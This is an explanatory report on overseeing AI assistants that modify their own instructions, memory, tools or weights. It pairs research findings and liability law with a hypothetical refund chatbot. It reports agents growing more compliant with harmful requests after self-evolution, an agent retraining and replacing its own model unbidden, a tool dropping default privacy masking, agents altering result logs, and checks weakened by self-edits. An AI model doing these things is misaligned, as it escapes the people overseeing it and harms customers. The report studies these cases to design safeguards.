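Getting better at ordinary tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models store lessons from harmless tasks only, then measured how often each agent carried out harmful requests. In a test with a web browser, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. It rose for all seven models in all three tests. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rates in the browser test stayed close to their starting levels, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

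This probably happens because the lessons all describe how to get a task done, which encourages the agent to act when it should refuse. Adding lessons about refusing harmful requests helped, but the agents then refused more harmless requests too. An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), found the same pattern in older models. The models in both studies are no longer current, and newer ones may resist it better.

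More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could change their own instructions, memory or tools. The changed assistants completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged ones. But they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the unchanged assistants never did.

That contrast exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had searched for tests that the changed assistant would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Across all 3,435 attempts in that search, the changed assistants failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%, and this gap of eight percentage points is a better guide to the effect of self-change. Both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the search kept revising tasks to find failures.

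The rate of unsafe behavior also varied with the kind of change, each of which accounted for 240 of the 720 tests. Assistants that changed their tools and skills behaved unsafely in 56% of their tests, compared with 39% for those that changed their instructions and 37% for those that changed their memory. One assistant built a tool that hid private details only on request, although hiding them had been the default. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could have stopped 71% of harmful outputs overall, but only 55% of those that involved tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. The owner of the support assistant should therefore be especially careful with edits to the routine that issues refunds, even if they look like minor cleanup.

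### Access that turns advice into action

A change to shared instructions reaches nearly everyone at once. The prompt that Argonne's team tried to repair handles 99.5% of AskALCF's traffic, so the side effect they found would have reached almost every user. In a support team of ten employees, by contrast, one person's misunderstanding affects only the customers that person talks to, and a colleague may notice it.

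A tool can change itself even when nobody meant to let it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports that an agent asked to fix an application retrained and replaced the model it ran on, without being instructed to do so. Giving a tool more access can also turn it from one that advises into one that acts, without anyone choosing this. Suppose the support assistant's owner approves every draft by hand, but a developer later lets the assistant write to the company's shared folder so that it can save reports. If the instruction file is in the same folder, the assistant can now publish its own edits without going through the approval screen.

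AskALCF avoids this by withholding merge rights from the model's account, so the model can't merge changes even if it fails to follow an instruction not to. To find out whether its own assistant is really advisory-only, the company should check what the assistant's account can write to, including the folders, training tools and release systems that somebody connected for another purpose.

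## Assigning responsibility for a change

Suppose the assistant uses its access to the shared folder to publish an incorrect line about refunds in its instructions, and some customers lose money. Colleagues will probably blame the owner of the instructions, although the owner never saw the new line. The company will have to compensate the customers, but the developer who gave the assistant access to the folder could most easily have prevented the harm. Blame, legal liability and the ability to prevent harm can therefore lie with three different parties. A company that confuses them may punish the owner and leave the assistant's access unchanged.

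### How people assign blame

Several research teams have asked members of the public to judge invented cases as if they were jurors. One such experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), analysed answers from 1,356 US adults about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less blame.

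Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table lists both sets of scores by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (2020 survey) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard (2020 survey) | 5.09 | 3.87 |
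| Standard (2023 survey) | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard (2023 survey) | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In a 2020 survey, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern three years later, but agreeing with the AI then raised the score by only 0.42 points. People may have become more used to AI making mistakes, although the two surveys also worded the question somewhat differently.

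A doctor who disagrees with an AI can be judged more harshly than one who had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

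*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 people that varied only the radiologist's routine. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The extra reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient, since the mistake and the injury were the same in both versions.

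Those experiments left the decision to a person. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines cars that share control with a driver. In each story, either the person or the car did the driving while the other watched for errors, and the car killed a pedestrian. An earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives average ratings from the first experiment, in which 786 people scored blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale.

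| What happened | Rating for the person | Rating for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine drove badly and the person failed to step in | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| The person drove badly and the machine failed to step in | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| One machine drove badly and a second machine failed to step in | No person driving | 67.5 for the first, 68.5 for the second |
| The machine wrongly overrode the person | 19.3 | 83.9 |
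| The person wrongly overrode the machine | 86.9 | 16.2 |

When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed whichever one had made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the person more. Participants also gave a machine that drove badly about 10 points less blame when a person supervised it than when another machine did, although it had driven in exactly the same way.

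An owner who approves a bad draft is in the position of the person in the top row, but the size of the difference is uncertain. After adjustment, it was about 17 points in Awad and colleagues' first two experiments but under 3 points in their largest, which had 2,000 people. All these studies also used short written stories, whereas real jurors would hear from expert witnesses, and an employer investigating a mistake would know the people involved.

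### What a named approver is worth

The person nearest to a failure may get the blame even when they had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system instead of the person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error on its front page. The operators had made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks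 about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but kept the reactor running. An owner who sees only the assistant's summary of a draft is in a similar position to those operators.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that official rules can produce this situation. Green surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that most research shows people can't do this reliably. Green argues that the rules also make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and move responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it.

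Green's clearest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. But the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they would still have received false matches.

Defenders of human approval can reasonably reply that a person whose name is on a change has a reason to read it, and that an investigator then knows whom to ask. Without a named approver, a draft may sit in a queue because everyone assumes someone else will handle it. AskALCF's required approver provides at least these benefits, even if reviewers in general miss many bad changes.

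The reply is more convincing about the record than about the incentive, because the mock-juror studies suggest that blame may push an approver towards saying yes. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who wrongly disagree with the AI can expect the disagreement to count against them, so some will order unnecessary tests instead. Similarly, an owner who rejects a good draft leaves a record of having ignored a warning, while one who approves a bad draft can say that the tests passed.

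A company can partly correct this by letting the owner answer "I can't tell" without penalty and send the draft to someone who can. It can also ask the owner to write down the refund terms from memory before opening the draft. The radiology follow-up suggests that people will judge an owner who does this less harshly, and Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people used an algorithm's advice. The company could also check the owner's note later to see whether they knew about an exception that the draft left out.

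Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. A company could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. A manager who wants to rely on the owner's approval as a safeguard should first show that the owner catches planted errors. If the owner misses most of them, later failures are largely the manager's responsibility.

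### US rules for software that advises

Courts have had little chance to settle who is liable when AI advice goes wrong. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the clinician responsible when an AI suggests a diagnosis and a clinician confirms or rejects it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. It also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

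Regulators have drawn a clearer line between advice and action. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. A transcript, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose readings.
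- It works from medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that issues a specific directive fails the third condition. The FDA makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, if the software meets the other conditions.

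Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can also qualify for the same exception, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA now treats urgency as a reason a clinician may be unable to review the advice independently, but that it has not defined which decisions are time-critical. The National Law Review adds that FDA will consider how automated the software is.

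This is a sensible way to separate advice from action, because advice that nobody has time to check is close to an order. But the fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. The maker doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review the advice, so Green's objection applies here too. The conditions also concern recommendations about patients, so a program could leave every treatment decision to a doctor, rewrite its own prompts every night, and remain outside the device rules as long as each new version met all four conditions.

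### Approving a class of changes in advance

When software does count as a device, its maker may need FDA's permission for significant changes. Seeking it each time would be slow for an AI system that improves every few weeks, so FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which covers a class of future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance on these plans for AI, says that a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce each change in the plan without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says that some changes outside the plan still require a new application.

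FDA guidance is not legally binding, and none of this applies to a refund chatbot, but the idea is useful outside medicine because it lets a person make one careful decision instead of approving hundreds of drafts. For example, the company could let the assistant update any refund period that contradicts the policy page, if the new line passes a test with questions from every group of customers and the old line stays available. Permission to "improve the refund answers" would be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what the changes might do or how to test them.

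Approval in advance also changes who has to answer for a mistake. If the assistant makes a change that the plan allows and a customer gets a wrong answer, the person who approved the plan has to explain why it allowed the change. If the change was outside the plan, the question is why the software let the assistant make it.

### EU rules on oversight and later changes

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority partly addresses Elish's concern, but overseers who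 are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it.

Article 15 of the Act also covers systems that keep learning after sale. It requires makers to reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. An assistant that learns from records of its own wrong answers would create such a loop.

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the maker specified in advance in the technical documents for that assessment don't count. FDA's change control plans work in much the same way. Under Article 25, an organization that substantially modifies a high-risk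 system it bought can take on the maker's duties. The Act is less clear about who made the modification when the system changed itself, especially if the maker built that ability and the customer switched it on.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

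The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, and courts judging whether a product was defective must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after sale. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. A vendor that keeps control of a self-changing tool would therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that the tool was safe when sold.

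The Directive also prevents a maker from avoiding liability by blaming a careless approver. If a defective product and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the maker's liability to the injured person stays the same, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. By contrast, the drivers' study found that a person's mistake reduced how much the public blamed the machine.

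Neither EU law would help the support assistant's customers much. A refund chatbot probably isn't high-risk, and the Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. Ordinary law on contracts and misleading statements matters more. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By that reasoning, a company is responsible for what its assistant tells customers, whether a person or the assistant wrote the instruction.

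### A record that answers all three questions

A usable record of an AI tool's change to itself includes who or what proposed the change, the evidence behind the proposal, and which person or check approved it. It also includes the exact version, what happened afterwards, and how the change was reversed, if it was.

In a hypothetical incident, the assistant changes the 30-day refund line to say that all annual subscribers have 14 days. The new line matches the policy page, but customers who bought through resellers still have 30 days under separate contracts. The owner approves the change, and three weeks later a reseller complains.

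| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Proposer | The assistant, running on version 41 of its instructions, after 23 reopened tickets |
| Evidence | Copies of the tickets and the policy page; a test on 300 past questions, none from resellers' customers |
| Approver or check | The test passed; the owner approved after 50 seconds; the screen showed both lines and the policy page, but no reseller contracts |
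| Version | The full text of versions 41 and 42; version 42 was live from 4 to 25 May |
| Effect | 640 refund conversations, in which 26 resellers' customers wrongly heard that they were too late |
| Rollback | The support manager restored version 41 on 25 May, which brought back the wrong 30-day promise to direct customers; version 43 corrected both on 26 May |

Without the record, most of the blame would probably fall on the owner, who clicked "approve". The record shows that the test contained no reseller questions and that the screen left out the contracts, but this doesn't automatically clear the owner. Approving the change in 50 seconds looks careless if the owner had negotiated the reseller contracts, but much more excusable if they had taken over the assistant a month earlier and nobody had mentioned resellers.

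The version and effect entries matter most for liability. The company owes the 26 customers whatever their contracts promise, no matter who approved the line, and the record identifies those customers and shows what they were told. It also shows that some direct customers may have received a 30-day promise during the rollback. The company's contract with the assistant's vendor determines whether it can recover any money from the vendor, but the proposer entry at least establishes that the vendor's software drafted the change.

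Several people could have prevented the harm. The owner could have asked about exceptions, and whoever designed the screen could have included the contracts. Whoever assembled the test could have stopped this line, and others like it, by adding a few questions from resellers' customers. Adding those questions is probably the best repair, because it doesn't depend on the next owner's memory. No one could have identified this repair from a record containing only "approved by owner, tests passed."

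The assistant's account should not be able to edit the record of changes, because some agents that can change themselves have altered how software records their results. When an automatic check approves a change, the entry should also name the person who chose the check and its limits, so that people know whom to ask about the approval.

The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That may be too short, because the Product Liability Directive generally gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If a maker fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise, so a missing record can harm the maker more than an unfavorable one.

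The company should also keep a record of drafts that never took effect. If the 30-day line had stayed in place because nobody opened the correction, there would be no approval to investigate. The record would need to show who received the draft, when, and whether anyone else could have acted while that person was away.

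## Setting the default for each kind of change

A company that keeps a record of unopened drafts will eventually ask whether the assistant should have published them itself. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) offered a simple method for deciding whether a person or a machine should act. The company would estimate how often each misses a real problem or raises a false alarm, how common the problem is, and how much harm each kind of mistake does, then choose whichever has the better expected value.

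The earlier comparison between warning and acting left out two things that matter for self-changes, an automatic check and the cost of review. Adding them takes eight quantities (the letters have new meanings here):

| Letter | Meaning | Passive advice | Habitual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of proposed changes that are harmful | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *b* | Benefit of a good change | 1 | 1 |
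| *h* | Loss from a harmful change | Varies | Varies |
| *u* | Share of good recommendations that people adopt | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| *v* | Share of harmful recommendations that people adopt | 0.04 | 0.864 |
| *r* | Cost of reviewing one proposal | 0 | 0 |
| *g* | Catch rate of the automatic check | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| *f* | False-block rate of the automatic check | 0.004 | 0.004 |

*value of advising, per proposal = (1 − p)ub − pvh − r*

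*value of acting after a check, per proposal = (1 − p)(1 − f)b − p(1 − g)h*

The first term in each line is the benefit from good changes that take effect, and the second is the loss from harmful ones. Since *b* is 1, an *h* of 20 means one harmful change cancels the benefit of 20 good ones.

The 5% is invented, and none of the measured rates comes from a tool that changes itself. The 4% comes from the passive display at Vanderbilt, and using it for both *u* and *v* assumes that people ignore good and bad advice equally often. The other measured rates are for commands in Claude Code: 97% comes from ordinary use, 86.4% and 89% from the study with planted dangerous commands, and 0.4% from an earlier version of the check.

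### Two worked cases

Out of 1,000 proposals, 950 are good and 50 are harmful. These are the numbers that take effect:

| | Good changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passive advice | 38 | 2 |
| Habitual approval | 921.5 | 43.2 |
| Acting after the check | 946.2 | 5.5 |

Acting puts about 908 more good changes and 3.5 more harmful ones into effect than passive advice does. Acting is therefore better unless a harmful change does more than about 260 times as much damage as a good one does good (908 ÷ 3.5). Above that ratio, the company is better off with passive advice, because hardly anyone reads the list of recommendations and so few harmful drafts take effect.

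Acting is better than habitual approval however large *h* is, because the check lets through more of the good changes and about an eighth as many of the harmful ones.

Both comparisons leave out the option of changing nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* includes it in the design of LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks.

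Doing nothing is worth zero here. Acting is better than doing nothing only while *h* is below 172 (946.2 ÷ 5.5), and passive advice only while *h* is below 19 (38 ÷ 2). At an *h* of 300, passive advice loses less than acting, but the company would do better still by switching the drafts off. At these rates, passive advice is never the best of the three options if the reviewer can't tell good drafts from bad ones, whatever the value of *h*.

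### How good the check has to be

A more careful reviewer might resemble the volunteers who saw the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. They approved 85.8% of the good requests and 24.2% of the harmful ones. The next table adds that reviewer and varies the check's catch rate, with everything else unchanged. Acting is better than each alternative when *h* is below the figure shown.

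| Catch rate of the check | Passive advice | Habitual approval | Careful review | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 260 | Any *h* | Any *h* | 172 |
| 83% | 140 | Any *h* | Any *h* | 111 |
| 50% | 39 | Any *h* | 10 | 38 |
| 19% | 24 | Any *h* | 4.6 | 23 |
| 10% | 21 | 14 | 4.0 | 21 |

The answer changes when the check becomes worse than the reviewer at stopping harm. This happens when the check's catch rate falls below 13.6% if the reviewer approves out of habit, or below 75.8% if the reviewer looks carefully. Even a poor check therefore stops more harm than a person who clicks "yes" to almost everything.

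The 19% row is a realistic possibility. Ji and colleagues found that catch rate for Claude Code's check when the limits of the user's permission were unclear, and a summary of their paper attributes much of the shortfall to file edits that the check did not monitor. An assistant's instructions usually sit in a file, so a check with that gap might not examine self-changes at all. At a catch rate of 19% and an *h* of 20, 1,000 proposals are worth 573 good changes with careful review and 136 if the assistant acts. Acting would be better only if the effort of reviewing each draft outweighed almost half the value of a good change.

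Two checks that look equally reliable can also suit different changes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared several checks with a trusted reference on simulated airline customer service. A language model acting as judge passed 10% of the failed conversations and rejected 21% of the successful ones. A program that compared the agent's actions with a list of expected actions passed 21% of the failed conversations and rejected 12% of the successful ones. Overall, the two agreed with the reference about equally well. If those rates held for self-changes, the program would be the better choice when *h* is below about 16, and the judge would be better above that.

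With only 20 tasks, the difference between the two may be due to chance. The judge's four wrong passes were all on the same task, and Wang and Qi estimate that its true miss rate could be as high as about 37%. They calculate that the judge would have to catch all of about 59 separate bad examples to show a miss rate of 5% or less. Few companies have that many examples of harmful edits to their own assistant.

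The share of harmful proposals may also be far above 5%. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules for themselves after a failure, then replayed earlier sessions with each new rule in force. Of the 803 rules judged by replay, 420 helped without visible damage, 172 did not fix the failure, and 211 (26%) fixed it but worsened something that had worked before. Some of the 211 may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but the replays probably also missed some damage, because each round included at most two sessions that had gone well on some measure.

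If the assistant's proposals had the same mixture, acting would be better than passive advice only up to an *h* of about 27, instead of 260, and better than no change only up to 18. Testing only whether the original failure had gone away would have led to accepting 631 of the rules, a third of which were harmful. The refund draft therefore also needs a test on questions it isn't meant to affect.

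### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation requires an average loss, and for some changes a few enormous losses determine that average. Suppose one harmful change in 1,000 causes a loss a million times the value of a good change. Those rare losses alone raise the average *h* to at least 1,000, far above the limit of 172. The company would go through about 180,000 proposals, on average, before the check let one of these changes through, so years without a disaster would be very weak evidence about the risk. A restriction that the assistant can't alter, such as a daily cap on refunds, solves the problem for payments by bounding *h*, but nothing equivalent exists for a promise made to every customer.

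Harm that takes a long time to find causes a different error. If a bad line does 2 units of harm for each day it is live, *h* is 14 if somebody notices after a week and 180 if it takes 90 days. That increase can make acting worse than doing nothing when it would otherwise be worthwhile. The harm can go unnoticed for that long in an average. In three trials by Wang and Qi, a change to the agent's prompt altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, but it helped about as often as it hurt, so the overall success rate barely moved.

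The calculation also treats each change separately. In one configuration tested by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent with self-written rules started slightly ahead of an unchanged agent and ended slightly behind it as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed its own test. A second safeguard retested the whole set, but it looked for large drops on stored cases, and this decline was small and spread over many tasks. The researchers tested five such trends, so a decline this clear could turn up by chance about one time in ten. Even so, a file of reasonable instructions could plausibly become a bad one this way.

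The most serious failure concerns changes to the check. Suppose the assistant proposes an edit to the check that ends all false blocks. Over the next 1,000 proposals, that saves about four good changes. If the edit also cuts the catch rate from 89% to 50%, it lets through about 20 more harmful changes, which at an *h* of 20 does as much harm as losing 390 good ones. No customer would notice on the day of the edit. The loss depends on how many later changes pass through the weaker check, so the company can't estimate it from the edit alone.

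A check can also stop working without anyone loosening it. Wang and Qi examined a language-model judge that was supposed to give low scores to training data dominated by a few examples. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score however lopsided the data was, and reported no error. All nine used the smallest of the three models tested, though so did most of the tests. Swapping the judge for a cheaper model therefore changes the check, even if the setting appears under "costs". As a quick test, Wang and Qi suggest removing the feature the check is meant to judge and seeing whether the score changes.

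### A table of defaults

Wang and Qi propose that a platform should refuse to let a change take effect without a person unless it has kept the old version and measured how well its check works. Their experiments support keeping the old version. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour. When they hid the old prompt and asked a model to write an undo, the share of tasks with the original outcome was 16 percentage points below normal.

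Their platform lets edits to prompts, tools and skills go ahead under this rule but requires a person to approve new model weights. They tested only prompt edits, and on only one platform. The defaults below are stricter for tools and for instructions that involve promises, because rolling back a change can't undo emails already sent or payments already made.

| Self-change | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
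| Notes that no conversation loads | Act and log | The note can't affect an answer, and deleting it removes it |
| Temporary settings, such as a backup model during an outage | Act at once, with an expiry time and a notice | The need is easy to confirm, and the change ends by itself |
| Notes about one customer that later conversations load | Act after a check, and record the source | A mistake reaches one person, but later notes may build on it |
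| Lasting settings | Act after a check and a veto window | The old value is easy to restore, but every conversation feels the effect |
| Tone and layout of instructions | Act after a check and a veto window, one passage at a time | A bad edit costs little; a rewrite of the whole file could drop company knowledge |
| Instructions about policy, prices or customers' rights, and notes that work like them | Advise after a check, and pause the topic if the current line is wrong | Nobody can take back a promise |
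| Tools and code | Advise after tests | The code can send money or data before anyone restores the old version |
| Model weights | Advise, with a saved copy of the old model | Nobody can read the difference, so testing has to find it |
| Permissions | Advise, and give the assistant's account no power to grant them | More access makes every other row riskier |
| Checks, evaluators and change records | Advise, with a second approver and no write access | A weaker check lets more harm through with every later change |

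A plan approved in advance can move a narrow class of edits, such as updating refund periods to match the policy page, to a more permissive default in the table.

Notes stored in an agent's memory get more caution than they appear to need. Tallam scores each part of an agent by how often it changes, how much else depends on it, and how hard it is to reverse and to observe. An agent's written description of itself scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the exact numbers mean little, but the order is sensible because a stored note's influence is so hard to trace.

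The survey of self-changing agents by Chen and colleagues adds that memory should rank below a user's explicit instructions and the system's own policy. In their example, an agent remembers that a user likes automatic reminders, and the user later asks for none while travelling. The agent should keep the first note as history and limit the second to the dates of the trip. The support assistant should take the same care with a note that a customer "gets 30 days", which may have been true of only one order.

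For permissions, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval is based on the agent as it was when the approval was given. If the agent later installs a package, rewrites its instructions or loads a new model, the approval in effect covers a different agent. One remedy is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its current instructions, model and tools, so that any change cancels them until someone approves the new version. This makes more sense for the bottom four rows than for every small edit, where it would bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading.

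### Veto windows and waiting periods

A veto window lies between advising and acting, and it costs something even when nobody uses it. Let *w* be the share of harmful changes that someone cancels after they have passed the check, and *D* the share of a good change's benefit that the company loses by waiting. If people never cancel good changes, the window is worth having when:

*p(1 − g)wh > (1 − p)(1 − f)Db*

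If a typical line stays in use for 100 days, a one-day window loses 1% of the line's benefit. For that window to be worthwhile with *h* at 20 and the earlier rates, someone has to cancel about 9% of the harmful changes that got past the check. The testers in the Claude Code study refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check had missed, or 5%. With *h* still at 20, a two-week window would not be worthwhile even if the owner cancelled every harmful change. With *h* at 100, it would be worthwhile if the owner cancelled about a quarter of them. Long windows therefore suit changes that could do a lot of damage, and only if somebody who knows the subject will review them.

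LookOut also asked and then waited, for longer when it estimated that the person probably wanted help. If nobody answered, it apologised and withdrew. Under a veto window, silence counts as consent. The hospitals' opt-out defaults still needed a clinician's signature. The company could come closer to that by letting the change go ahead only if the owner has opened the notice, and otherwise sending it to a second person.

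AI companies face the same choice on a much larger scale when they use a new model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that the evaluator METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

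Amodei recommends a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, as a rule for the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if a loss of control were six model generations away, and each wait stopped all progress, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks the company should stop instead.

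Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the waits, so progress would not stop entirely. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the same wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland still calls the effect non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique.

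Unlike a veto window, Anthropic's wait leaves the new model available for other work and delays only the next round of improvement. The support assistant could have a similar rule that after any change to the refund instructions, only a person can change them again for two weeks. The good line would go live at once, and complaints about a bad one would have time to arrive before the assistant built on it. The rule would also need to cover notes and settings, or the assistant could keep changing how it handles refunds through them, much as researchers can carry on with last month's model.

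### Advice only, or action by default

Someone could reasonably reject a ten-row table and make the assistant advisory-only for every kind of change. It is easy to verify that an account has no write access, but sorting edits into rows takes judgement, and an edit filed under "tone" can delete the sentence about resellers. Most companies have also never measured how well their check works, and the evidence from Tayebati and colleagues suggests that a quarter of proposals could be harmful. Waiting a day for a person to approve a change rarely does much harm.

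An advisory-only tool can still use the check. In *AskALCF*, a change has to improve the cases it was meant to fix and leave a set of control cases stable, and people still decide whether it reaches users. Suppose the careful reviewer sees only drafts that have passed the 89% check, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the check's. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 812 good changes and 1.3 harmful ones would take effect. This is better than using the check alone when *h* is above about 32, and better than making no changes when *h* is below about 610. These figures leave out the work of reviewing and are probably optimistic, because a harmful draft that passes the check may well get past the reviewer too.

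One argument for acting by default is that a strict default can end with no check at all, because people may respond to repeated requests by allowing almost everything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for letting commands through, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Good changes also go unmade while a tool waits for approval, so the 30-day line misleads customers for another day. Business customers who adopted the automatic check also produced about 25% more pull requests, although busier teams may have been more likely to adopt it.

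A tool that acts by default can still return decisions to a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar rule for the assistant would suspend its automatic edits after a few rejected drafts, because by then something has probably gone wrong with whatever is producing the drafts.

This argument is convincing for the upper half of the table, where a bad edit does little harm and a person would probably approve it without much scrutiny, but it is much weaker for the refund line. Claude Code checks for actions that destroy data or send it somewhere it shouldn't go, and a false statement about refunds does neither. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a new refund promise to every customer is one of those changes.

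## Testing the default and changing it

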